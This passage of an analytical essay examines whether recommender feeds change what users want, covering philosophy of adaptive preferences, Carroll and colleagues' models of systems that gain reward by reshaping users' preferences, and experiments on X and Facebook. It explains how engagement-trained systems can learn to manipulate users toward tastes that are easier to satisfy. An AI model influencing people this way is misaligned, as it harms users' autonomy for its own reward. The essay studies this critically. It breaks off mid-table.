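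Colburn takes an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema inserts single frames advertising ice cream into a film. They pass too quickly for anyone to notice, but during the interval the audience wants ice cream. People assume they want it because it is delicious. If the manager tells them about the frames, they may find another reason to want ice cream or disown the craving. Either way, the frames alone no longer explain a sincere preference. Crisp also imagines a cosmetics brand, Pongo Peach, whose advertisements work through an unconscious desire for adventure. An advertisement that openly told people to buy Pongo Peach if they had a sense of adventure would seem silly.

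The fox's preference has a covert explanation too. He can't keep thinking the grapes are sour if he realises he thinks so only because they are out of reach. The keen cook knows why she took up cooking, and her plan still works. Colburn adds that she could even ask somebody else to change her tastes by hidden methods, because the decision would be hers. For the same reason, Ruth could autonomously ask an app to wean her off political clips without telling her how.

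Much of a feed's influence is unnoticed but not covert in Colburn's sense. The neighbour could learn that two years of clips had created a taste for political argument and reply, "Yes, that's how I got into it." People say the same about a sport they discovered through a flatmate, and knowing how they came to like it doesn't make them like it less.

But suppose the neighbour watches the clips because "this is what everyone is talking about". In fact, the system picked them because people with similar records watch them for longer, and hardly anyone else in town has seen them. Once the neighbour learns this, he or she no longer has that reason to watch. Similarly, Farah can't treat her feed as evidence of her own conservatism once she learns that it reflected her address. On Colburn's account, the objection therefore applies most clearly when people's preferences depend on a false idea of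 what their feed represents.

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, argues that Colburn's account fails to establish that anything is wrong with preferences formed covertly. In the account's favour, we normally take people's own reasons seriously when we explain what they value. If a man says he practises the harp because he wants to play it well, other people will usually give the same explanation. But they won't accept a brainwashed cult member's explanation that he has seen the light, and that is a good reason to deny that he decided for himself.

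Covert influence on a preference is a weaker reason to think that satisfying the preference does the person no good. In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015), Colburn holds that satisfying a preference contributes to our lives going well only if the preference has no covert explanation. This is hard to accept even in the cinema, where someone led by hidden frames in a film to want an ice cream may still enjoy it.

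### Scarcity and abundance

In Elster's sour grapes example, the fox stops wanting the grapes because it can't reach them. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this as one type of adaptation, a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something unattainable. The neighbour never felt this discomfort and acquired a taste for the clips because they were always available. That taste is adaptive in a loose sense, because it fits what the feed made available, but the fable doesn't explain how it arose.

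People who use a feed can still develop sour grapes. Ruth might fall so far behind with bookkeeping that she decides the course was a waste of time. Someone else might select a chronological view every day for a week, find each time that the app has switched back by the next day, and conclude that chronological feeds are dull anyway. Like the fox, both would be dismissing something they had failed to get. Elster's concept therefore fits what a service leaves out or makes difficult better than what it shows people all day.

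Economists use "adaptive" in a sense closer to the neighbour's case. In *Can We Maintain Normative Individualism when Allowing for Preferences to Be Adaptive?*, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker applies it to preferences that shift towards past consumption, so that people often value what they already have above the alternatives. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), he proves that, under certain technical conditions, people with such preferences will not end up where they began if they move through a series of situations, each of which they prefer to the last at the time of moving. Economists can then still talk about improvement even though people's tastes have changed.

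This result is reassuring only if the person prefers each step before taking it. The neighbour never chose a week of arguments over a week of recipes. The system changed the mixture gradually, based only on what the neighbour watched.

Habit may also shape users' preferences. Norlock argues in *Free and Always Will Be?* that platforms reward users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, and that users get used to checking for the next reward. This can affect even users who are not addicted. In Norlock's view, we may join freely, but our ability to decide weakens as we use the service, so we are "not as free to leave social media as we are to enter". An experiment by Allcott and colleagues supports part of this argument, since people who were paid to cut back continued to use the apps less after the payments stopped.

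Norlock also thinks that new users can't give informed consent to how a service will change them. She adapts the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, one that changes people in ways they can't appreciate in advance. Nobody can predict whether a burst of insults from strangers will pass quickly or permanently change how they see themselves and other people. Choosing settings may involve a similar problem. When the neighbour asks for more debates, they are also choosing what to get used to, and may not know what another year of debates will be like.

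Habit is a good explanation for why someone opens an app every night at ten, but a weaker one for why that person comes to believe that the debates are important.

Critics might prefer to call the whole process manipulation. Graff reports a definition by Pepp and colleagues that avoids asking whether a company or an algorithm has intentions. On this view, an influence counts as manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to have the effect it does. Suppose the system shows the neighbour angry clips because similar users watch them, and a taste for anger develops as a side effect. This is not manipulation, because the change of taste does not help explain why the system selected the clips. But if many months of training have led the system to show such clips because they make people easier to satisfy later, the influence meets the condition. The clips could be identical in both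 cases, and Graff points out that a neural network's selections often cannot be explained in enough detail to tell which case applies.

The objection is the same whichever of these labels is used. "Preference shift", meaning a change in what a user wants that results from using the system, covers all the cases without implying that the change is bad. The narrower terms help in deciding how to respond. People who stopped wanting something because they couldn't have it may want it again once it is available, so restoring a missing option can help. Restoring options does much less for a habit, which usually takes some time away from the system to break. If a system selects clips because they change people's tastes, the company needs to change what it trains the system to achieve.

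### If every preference has causes

One reply is that all preferences have causes outside the person. Ruth's wish to become a bookkeeper may have come from an aunt or a poster on a bus. Karavolas observes that people always form preferences from a limited set of options, and that even siblings brought up together have different ones. Brown argues that recommendations from friends, relatives and guidebooks partly make us who we are. If an outside cause were enough to disqualify a preference, no choice would be autonomous, including the choice to delete an app.

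This reply defeats any version of the objection that relies on outside causes alone. Few philosophers defend such a version, and Colburn dismisses the demand for choices free of all influence as a straw man. Defenders of the objection have to say which influences are the problem. Karavolas compares the fox's opinion of the grapes with her own dislike of spicy food. She knows that she might have enjoyed spicy food if she had grown up eating it, and she can say so while still disliking it. The fox does not know that his situation has affected his opinion.

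A feed also differs from a cousin or a poster. Ruth's cousin sent her one clip, and Ruth could ask why or tell her to stop. The system has shown her thousands of clips and adjusted the selection to her reactions, without giving a reason she could dispute. These are differences of degree, but Graff holds that autonomy is a matter of degree too. The philosophers Nys and Engelen object that chance moods and surroundings often keep people from deciding autonomously even without a feed. Graff replies that a feed can do harm even if people are never perfectly autonomous, so long as it is likely to leave them substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be.

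The neighbour's taste for debates is therefore not suspect just because the feed helped to cause it. A critic has to identify a specific problem with how the feed did so, such as giving the neighbour a false impression of what other people are watching.

### Calling other people's preferences adaptive

Another reply is that critics who call a preference adaptive may overlook how much the people who hold it already understand about it. Uma Narayan describes the women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They acknowledge that this severely limits their education and mobility and makes them dependent on men, but they also value the propriety and social standing it brings. Friedman makes a similar point about women who stay in abusive relationships, some of whom may have thought critically about leaving and decided against it.

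The neighbour might have thought about it too, and could say, "I know it's mostly theatre, but I live alone and it's lively." Someone who answers like this understands the appeal and some of the drawbacks. Telling them that they really prefer recipes would be rude, and probably wrong.

Serene Khader's account lets a critic fault a preference without denying that it belongs to the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes her view as "weak perfectionist", meaning roughly that it judges preferences partly by whether they are compatible with a flourishing life. On this view, a preference can be both adaptive and autonomous. A critic could say that the clips are depriving the neighbour of sleep, and that the company should stop promoting them so heavily, without claiming that the neighbour doesn't know what they want.

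Companies may be the most likely to misuse the objection. A company could dismiss a user's request for "less politics" as only a product of the feed and continue to maximise viewing time. That would be inconsistent, because the feed also influences how long the user watches. Karavolas worries that some theories of autonomy would always count members of oppressed groups as not autonomous. Similarly, people may question whether a feed user's tastes are really their own more often when the user is a teenage girl who watches make-up tutorials than when he is a man who watches hours of football highlights.

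These points limit how other people may use the objection, but they don't refute it. The neighbour's confidence can't settle the matter, because a cult member may also insist that his beliefs are his own. Norlock disputes Narayan's minimal standard, arguing that variable rewards can undermine autonomy without coercion. A company can respect the neighbour's request for more debates, and a regulator or the neighbour can still ask whether the company should have cultivated that taste.

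### Choosing to leave

The objection also applies most strongly to preferences that match what the system rewards. The neighbour's request for more debates fits that description, but Ruth's request for fewer does not, since a system that learned from her viewing had no incentive to encourage it. Her wish probably came from something other than the ranking, such as her sister, her tiredness or her own judgement.

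The objection also gives no reason to prefer the default feed to one the user has adjusted. If Ruth changes nothing, the system still relies on behaviour it has influenced, and she has no say in how it does so. Removing the settings would leave the influence in place and take away one of her few means of resisting it. Even the neighbour's request is no worse in this respect than the feed the neighbour would get without it.

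A user's wish to leave a feed can also be suspect, because a company might make its free feed irritating to sell a calmer one by subscription. People also keep their tastes when they leave, so if the neighbour moved to Bluesky, they might well pick the angriest custom feed on the first evening.

The reply is weakest for people who never want anything different. Alice has given up on French, so she will not open the settings to ask for more time to study it, and what happens to her depends almost entirely on the default.

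## Whether recommenders in fact change what people want

The neighbour who went from recipes to political clips is invented, so the example isn't evidence of how often real feeds change what people want. The claim that they do has several versions, and each needs its own evidence. A system may have an incentive to change preferences, because its training rewards it for making users easier to please. It may change them as a side effect, with no such incentive. Or it may change only what people do. If the app shows the neighbour more political clips, the neighbour will probably watch more of them, but may still want recipes as much as ever.

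Evidence for one version of the claim that recommenders change what people want can be weak evidence for another. A recommender may have an incentive to change users' preferences but never find a way to do it. Because platforms mostly record behaviour, a change in what users want can look the same in their data as a change in the options users are shown.

### Why influence can pay

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend a standard model from reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding it for results over a series of steps. The standard model has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores every action. In the extended version, called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the person's way of scoring can change, and the system's actions can change it. The model has five parts:

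- States describe the situation outside the person's head, such as which posts are available.
- Cognitive states, written θ, cover everything inside the person that affects how they judge what happens, including preferences, beliefs and moods.
- Actions are what the system can do, such as showing a certain kind of post or doing nothing.
- Transitions give the probability of each next state and next cognitive state, given the current ones and the action.
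- A family of reward functions contains one function for each cognitive state, so the same person can score the same video differently at different times.

Their main example is Bob, who has two possible cognitive states. In his natural state he dislikes conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he is back in his natural state. His scores are as follows (the figures for doing nothing come from a mathematically identical example in the appendix, about a personal trainer).

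| Bob's cognitive state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

The natural Bob would not want the feed to show him conspiracy theories even if he came to believe them, and the influenced Bob would want it to show them even if he stopped believing them, so no way of running the feed is best by both standards.

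A recommender trained to maximise engagement over time scores each step by how the user reacts at that moment. Starting from the natural Bob, the totals over *H* steps are:

Doing nothing throughout = 10*H*

Influencing throughout = −100 + 100(*H* − 1)

| Steps the system plans for | Doing nothing | Influencing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

A system that plans only one or two steps ahead doesn't turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but one that plans three or more steps ahead does, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss of 100. Training favours this policy because its total is higher, so the system doesn't need to intend the change or represent what a conspiracy theory is.

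Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for people who have two possible cognitive states and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the best long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the change, because the later gains will eventually outweigh any initial loss.

The incentive exists only if the influenced person is easier to please. If the influenced Bob gave conspiracy theories only 10 points a step, the system would never recover the first 100. Whether some tastes are more rewarding to serve than others in real feeds is an empirical question. In earlier work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues suggest that they might be, because the service may have more content for some tastes and because people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones. Both reasons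 seem likely to apply to political argument.

How far ahead a real system optimises also matters. Most large feeds rank posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, which covers only the user's response to the next post. But a company that keeps adjusting the weights to raise retention over several months is optimising over a much longer period, and could end up favouring whatever makes users easier to retain without anyone there knowing why it works.

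Making every system optimise only for the next step would not solve the problem. Such systems would always choose clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the service some trust later. A system that plans further ahead may avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer planning horizons.

The argument that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist because 800 points is more than 100 assumes that a person's satisfaction at different times can be added up, and that a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. The natural Bob could also object that his −100 was too mild, given what would follow. If he had said −1,000, influencing him would have scored lower over ten steps than leaving him alone. But the influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and it is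 hard to say where these revisions should stop.

### Serving the preferences Bob started with

One remedy is to score every step by the preferences the person had at the beginning. This works if Bob is in his natural state when the system starts, because each conspiracy video then counts as −100 throughout.

But suppose the system first learns Bob's preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist. Every conspiracy video counts as +100 and every step without one as −100, so the system keeps recommending them. If Bob then changes his mind after a long talk with his sister, he would score the videos at −100, but the system would still count them as +100 and steer him back. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again from time to time may not solve the problem, because while he is locked in he will say he is happy with his feed.

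A system that serves initial preferences can even have an incentive to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. The system encourages him to become one. He then finds he hates it, but the system keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences should count, and find that each either permits bad influence or is too cautious to be of much use.

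### Giving Bob a setting

The published example has no settings. Suppose the app also had a switch marked "Show me more of this", which Bob could turn on or off for conspiracy theories and which the system had to follow. The switch's effect on Bob would depend on when he first got to use it.

| When Bob gets the switch | What he chooses | Total over three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Nothing | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
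| After the first step | More conspiracy theories | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Before the first step | No conspiracy theories | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |

If Bob gets the switch after the first step, he ends up with the same feed he would have had without it. The system shows him conspiracy theories once, which he hates. By the next step his preferences have changed, and he asks for more. From then on he requests every video he sees, and the company accurately records that he did. By making these requests, he approves the influence that led him to make them. The late switch doesn't weaken the system's incentive either, because influencing Bob at the first step still leads to 100 points rather than 30.

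If Bob gets the switch before the first step, he turns conspiracy theories off and stays as he is. The early switch is better by the standards Bob had when he first opened the app. But it lowers total engagement from 100 to 30, so a company that tried both designs and kept the one with higher engagement would keep the late switch.

On real services, people can usually change settings from the first day, but they would have to know then what they might later need protection from. Controls such as Instagram's topic panel start from interests the system has already inferred, so they come after a person has watched a good deal.

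The example may make the problem look worse than it is, because Bob changes his mind completely in a single step. Real tastes probably change more slowly. Someone who has moved a quarter of the way towards liking conspiracy theories may still dislike them, notice that the feed has become odd, and turn them off. A switch could help that person a lot, even if it arrives late.

### Shifts as a side effect

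A system that optimises only for the next click could still change what people want. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues tested this in simulation, where they could see users' preferences directly. They represented each preference as a direction on a circle and started a group of simulated users with preferences around 130 degrees. At every step, a user saw a list of items and usually picked one close to their current preference. Their preference then moved a little towards one that would be convenient to hold, given the content they had come to expect.

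The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement over the whole sequence and a short-sighted one to maximise it only at the next step. They also ran a recommender that chose at random, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The long-term recommender moved users' preferences far from where they began and gathered them in one small region. The short-sighted one had a similar but much weaker effect. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and tended to drift in the opposite direction.

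The researchers then scored the items users had picked against three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By starting preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
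| Long-term, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored highest of the three when judged by users' final preferences and lowest when judged by their initial ones. A company that could see only current engagement would think it the best. The short-sighted recommender also lost much of its value when judged by initial preferences, although it was optimised only for the next click. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), an earlier account of the project, had already warned that short-sighted systems could cause systematic and unwanted shifts in preferences.

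The bottom row shows a recommender that was penalised when its choices suited users' current preferences but not the other two sets. It kept users' preferences closer to where they started. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of almost 30 per cent.

This shows only that such shifts can happen. The simulated users adapt their tastes because the researchers programmed them to, following a model from economics. The researchers also made users more predictable in two regions of the circle, so that a recommender would gain by moving them there, and they acknowledge that real services may not have this feature. The preferences they model are also closer to momentary inclinations than to anything a person would defend on reflection.

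The method may be more useful than the result. The team trained a second model only on records of what users saw and picked, which any platform has. This model estimated the hidden preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules. A company could try something similar before it releases a new ranking system, although it couldn't check the estimates because it wouldn't know real people's true preferences.

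### Twenty years of book ratings

In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) examined whether Amazon's book recommendations made it harder for people to change their preferences between 1998 and 2018.

The study uses a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which other researchers had developed on film ratings. For each category of book, such as thrillers, it scores each book by combining the reader's star rating with how well the book fits the category. The reader's usual range is their recent average score plus or minus two standard deviations. A reader counts as having changed preference when their scores go from above this range to below it, and the barrier is the sum of the scores in between. Someone who rates one thriller very highly, then six more in the usual way, then one very badly, has a higher barrier than someone with only two thrillers in between. The idea is that the first reader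 had to do more to signal the change.

The barrier rose by about 1.8 per cent a year, or about 43 per cent over the two decades. The estimate allows for how active each reader was and for differences between readers and between categories.

The sample limits what the result can show. The data contain about 51 million ratings by 15 million people, but Rystrøm kept only people who had more than 20 ratings and had changed a preference by this definition. That left a little over 50,000 readers, or about one in 300. They are unusually keen raters, so the result may not hold for ordinary customers. The definition also excludes anyone whose tastes Amazon had fixed so firmly that they never changed, and these are the people who matter most to the theory. The measure would therefore miss any rise in their number.

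Ratings also give a poor picture of the recommender, which probably learns far more from what people browse and buy. The study has no comparison group, and Amazon's stock, customers and reviewing habits all changed a great deal in twenty years. Any of these changes might have raised the barrier. Rystrøm says the study offers no "smoking gun", which seems right. It is consistent with recommendations making tastes harder to change, but also with several more ordinary explanations.

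In contrast, an older study of the film site MovieLens, which Rystrøm cites, found that the range of films users saw narrowed slightly over time, but less for those who followed the site's recommendations than for those who didn't.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Experiments on real people avoid many of these problems, because researchers can change the feed for randomly chosen users and leave it unchanged for the rest. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative one for this question. In the summer of 2023, the researchers, who worked independently of X, randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to either the "For you" feed, which the algorithm selects and orders, or the chronological "Following" feed. Participants agreed to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks in return for a small payment.

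About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the study, so the researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The effects below are in standard deviations. An effect of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of a typical group to about the 55th percentile.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (1,206 users began without it) | Algorithm switched off (3,759 users began with it) |
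|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06, not significant |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04, not significant |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00, not significant |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01, not significant |
| Party loyalty and hostility to the other party | 0.00, not significant | 0.00, not significant |
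| Following conservative activists | +0.18 | −0.01, not significant |

Each column compares people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. Switching the algorithm on made people use X more and moved some of their political opinions to the right. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching it off did not move opinions back. Neither change had a detectable effect on wellbeing.

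Gauthier and colleagues also used a browser extension to record what each feed contained. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one. Posts from news organisations made up 11.3 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 26.7 per cent of the chronological one, while political activists and entertainment had a larger share of the algorithmic feed.

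They explain that the effect is one-way because users who came across conservative activists in the algorithmic feed started to follow them, and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. The option of choosing a chronological feed therefore doesn't take people back to where they started if the algorithm has already changed whom they follow.

The evidence that people start following new accounts is good. Among users who began without the algorithm, those who switched it on were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts than those who didn't. The researchers also compared the two groups' chronological feeds at the end of the study, whichever feed people were using. The feeds of those who had switched the algorithm on had 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts, although few participants ran the extension needed for this comparison.

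The evidence that people keep following the accounts afterwards is less direct. The researchers collected lists of followed accounts from 2,387 participants only once, after the experiment, so they could not observe whether individuals dropped accounts once the algorithm was switched off. They infer persistence from the users who began with the algorithm on. About 10 per cent of those whose algorithm was switched off followed conservative accounts, as did about 10 per cent of those who stayed on it. If people tended to drop such accounts without the algorithm, the share should have been lower in the first group. The inference is reasonable, since most people rarely unfollow accounts, but seven weeks may be too short to detect gradual unfollowing.

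The two kinds of user may differ as well. Those who began on the chronological feed had chosen it, since the algorithmic feed is the default on X. They were slightly older, better educated and more frequent users. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the contrast, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that something they couldn't measure, such as a desire for control, might explain part of it. If so, the result is rather awkward for those who defend giving users options, because the people whose opinions moved had already used a setting to avoid the algorithm.

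It is still unclear whether the algorithm changed what anyone wanted. A person who starts following an activist may have acquired a new taste, or may have just discovered someone who suits a taste they already had. The change in opinions suggests that discovery is not the whole explanation, but opinions about Ukraine are different from preferences about what a feed shows. The effects were also concentrated among Republicans and independents, and were measured on one platform during one summer.

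### The 2020 election experiments

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no such effects. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some consenting users from the default feeds to chronological ones for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms and were less active on them. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language.

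Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* lists no significant differences in the participants' polarisation, political knowledge or voter turnout. Two related experiments had similar results. In one, researchers removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users for three months, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* reports that these people saw much less political news, clicked less and knew less about the news, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. In the other, researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, which did not change attitudes either. Andy Guess of Princeton, who worked on the studies, discusses that experiment in Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*.

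These are the clearest cases of behaviour changing while measured attitudes stayed the same. People who lost the ranked feed used the app less, so the ranking had evidently been increasing their use, but their political attitudes showed no clear change. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring a change in values from a change in clicks.

The results don't rule out an effect from the algorithms, though. Participants who moved to the chronological feed lost the algorithm, often after years of using it. The X experiment also found no effect from removing the algorithm, and found effects only among people who hadn't used it for a while and then had it turned on. According to Tech Policy Press, the researchers themselves thought three months might be too short. Feelings about political parties are also very stable, particularly during an election, and Gauthier and colleagues found that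 they didn't change on X in either direction. A test that measures only such feelings could easily miss a new appetite for political argument.

Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether fit this explanation. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. People who deactivate lose both the ranking and the accounts they follow, but they also lose everything else on the platform, so these studies can't isolate the effect of the followed accounts.

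### Moving posts up and down

A more targeted change to the feed can shift even people's feelings about the other party. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 participants during the 2024 presidential campaign. A large language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. Software then moved those posts up the feed for some participants and down for others, while they used the site as usual.

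Northeastern University reported that people who saw less of this material felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points cooler. The software reordered posts without removing any, and Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, said that participants basically couldn't notice the reordering.

Two points is a small change, but it came from less than two weeks of reordering, and it went in both directions, which makes a fluke less likely. The result probably differs from those of the other experiments because of what changed in the feed. Replacing a whole ranking alters many things at once, and some may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, the chronological feed brought more political content but less incivility. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the position of posts that were likely to affect how people felt about their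 opponents.

The experiment is good evidence that the order of a feed can affect users without their noticing, but weaker evidence that it changes what they want. Someone can feel a little cooler towards the other party for a week and still want the same things from their feed.

Allcott and colleagues found a lasting drop in app use, which comes closer to measuring what people want because it suggests that using an app makes people want to use it more. But their study didn't change the ranking, so it doesn't show how much of the habit is due to the recommender.

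To test the neighbour's story, researchers would need to ask people what they would like to see, in recipes as well as politics, and then change the ranking for half of them. They would need to ask again a year or two later, and then give everyone the same feed for a while to see whether the two groups still chose differently.

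## Which shaped preferences still count as the user's own

Even if a long experiment showed that a ranking had changed what people wanted, the new preferences could still be their own. Every preference has causes, so a useful test has to distinguish influence that undermines autonomy from influence that doesn't.

Owen, an invented user, drives a delivery van. For years he listened to the rock music of his teens. Then his music app began adding fado, a mournful style of Portuguese song, to the end of his playlists, and he let it play because he was driving. Three years later he listens to little else, has started learning Portuguese and is glad that he loves the music. The company picked fado because listeners like him had kept their subscriptions longer after hearing it and because the recordings cost less than famous rock songs, not for Owen's sake.

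Like Bob, whom a recommender turns into a conspiracy theorist in the model by Carroll and colleagues, Owen ends up wanting what the system showed him. Most people would accept Owen's new taste and worry about Bob's, so a good test should distinguish the two cases.

### Knowing how the preference arose

One possible test is whether the influence would still work if the user knew about it, which is roughly Colburn's account of covert influence. Owen would probably still love the singing if the company told him about the subscriptions and the cheap recordings, because those facts were never his reason for loving it.

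This test differs from a simpler one that defines manipulation as hidden influence. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that this definition covers too many cases and also misses some. Many unnoticed influences are harmless, such as the order of sandwiches on a café menu. Other influences work in full view. Viewers know that the next video will start automatically, and many watch it anyway. If manipulation had to be hidden, a company could end it just by disclosing it. Ashton and Franklin, in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, also hold that someone can manipulate us even if we know how the manipulation works.

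*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that many AI systems may already count as covert because people understand so little about them, and that even designers don't fully understand some models. Nearly every personalised feed could therefore fail the simpler test. Colburn's test is narrower, but Owen can't be told the real explanation unless somebody knows it.

Another candidate is Christman's condition, under which a preference is not the user's own if the user would reject it on learning how it was formed. Owen might be annoyed with the company for saving money on him but still love fado. *SHAPE* (2023), a framework for judging influence, groups the common objections under secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and "exogeneity", which includes influence that serves someone else's interests. The cheap recordings raise this last objection, but a company can treat a user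 badly even if the resulting taste is the user's own.

Both tests rely on what the person thinks after the change. If Bob learned that his feed showed him conspiracy theories because they kept people watching, and said he was grateful it did, he would pass too.

### What the user wanted beforehand

Meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, can help identify which shaped preferences still count as the user's own, because a person can have them before the system has had any influence. Ashton and Franklin distinguish several kinds. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves. People also have preferences about their future tastes. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them. A person can also disapprove of a guilty pleasure and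 still not want to lose it.

People generally welcome changes in their tastes that they start themselves by seeking knowledge or experience, but object to changes that somebody else causes without their permission.

Suppose Owen ticked "help me discover new music" when he joined. His love of fado then fits a wish he had before the app could influence him, although he might not have agreed to a method that favoured cheap recordings. If he had written "just rock, please", his new taste would fail the test, even if he is happy with it now. But most people have no wish about a genre they have never heard of, so the test doesn't settle whether a new taste for it is their own.

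Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing an item likely to change someone's preferences. They compare this to film classification, which warns people about a film's content in advance. A music recommender would first have to predict how a song will change a listener's tastes, perhaps over several years, and asking before every song would be too disruptive. Asking about a general direction, such as more unfamiliar music, is more realistic.

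They also regard meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish. They concede that a recommender could try to shift meta-preferences too, and leave open how easy this would be. What Owen said on his first day is therefore safer evidence than what he says in his third year, though it may be out of date.

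### A limit on how far a system may move someone

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes limiting how much a system influences people. The system could serve their wellbeing only within several constraints on how it changes them. The paper calls these constraints meta-preferences, but they are restrictions on the system that a user may or may not want.

The constraint they call bounded influence compares the preferences a person develops under the system with those the person would develop under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. Write θ for the person's preferences, *d* for a measure of distance between two sets of preferences, and *t* for the time step. The constraint has three parts:

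Gap at step *t*: Δ(*t*) = *d*(expected θ under the system, expected θ under the baseline)

Per-step cap: Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step

Total budget: Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*

"Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the measure of distance, the cap δ or the budget *B*.

Owen's preference could be the share of his listening he would give to fado if he picked every song himself. Suppose that share would have stayed at zero under the baseline, the cap is 0.2 and the yearly budget is 2.5. The table compares a gradual change with a sudden one.

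| | Gradual change | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in month 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Gap in month 12 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Largest change in any month | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Total of the monthly gaps | 3.90 | 2.40 |
| Within the cap and the budget? | No | Yes |

Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline. The gradual change exceeds the cap in month five, while the sudden one never does. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare each month with the one before.

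The budget also counts a lasting change again every month. If Owen's share stayed at 0.2 for a thirteenth month, the total would reach 2.6 and break the budget, although he had not changed any further. Because the formula compares averages, it could also miss a system equally likely to push someone towards either of two opposite extremes.

The result depends most on the baseline. Without the app, Owen might have listened to a radio station that never plays fado, or worked with a Portuguese colleague who played it in the van. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline varies, and suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where people's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence.

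In their earlier simulations, Carroll and colleagues penalised the wrong kind of preference shift, which they identified using random recommendations as the baseline. Ashton and Franklin think the penalty was right but object to the baseline, since a user may welcome a shift that random recommendations would never have caused. In the later model, where a feed can show either news or clickbait, Carroll and colleagues defined "doing nothing" as showing news, and called the choice somewhat arbitrary.

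Whoever sets the baseline decides how much influence the system appears to have, which is a good reason not to let a company set its own baseline unchecked. A company that compared each year's feed with the previous year's could report a small difference every time, even if its users' preferences changed a lot over a decade.

Even with an agreed baseline, the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is welcome. Owen is glad of a large change, while a slight push towards an eating disorder could be well within the limit on size.

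### Eight rules for earlier and later preferences

Carroll and colleagues have eight rules for choosing which preferences to serve, and they try them out on several examples, including Bob, Derek (who longs to be a poet but would hate it) and Diana. Diana, tired and scrolling on her couch, doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise, but after exercising she is glad of the nudges and wants more. The table lists what a system following each rule would do if Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories, Derek is not yet a poet and Diana is tired.

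| Rule | Preferences that count | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
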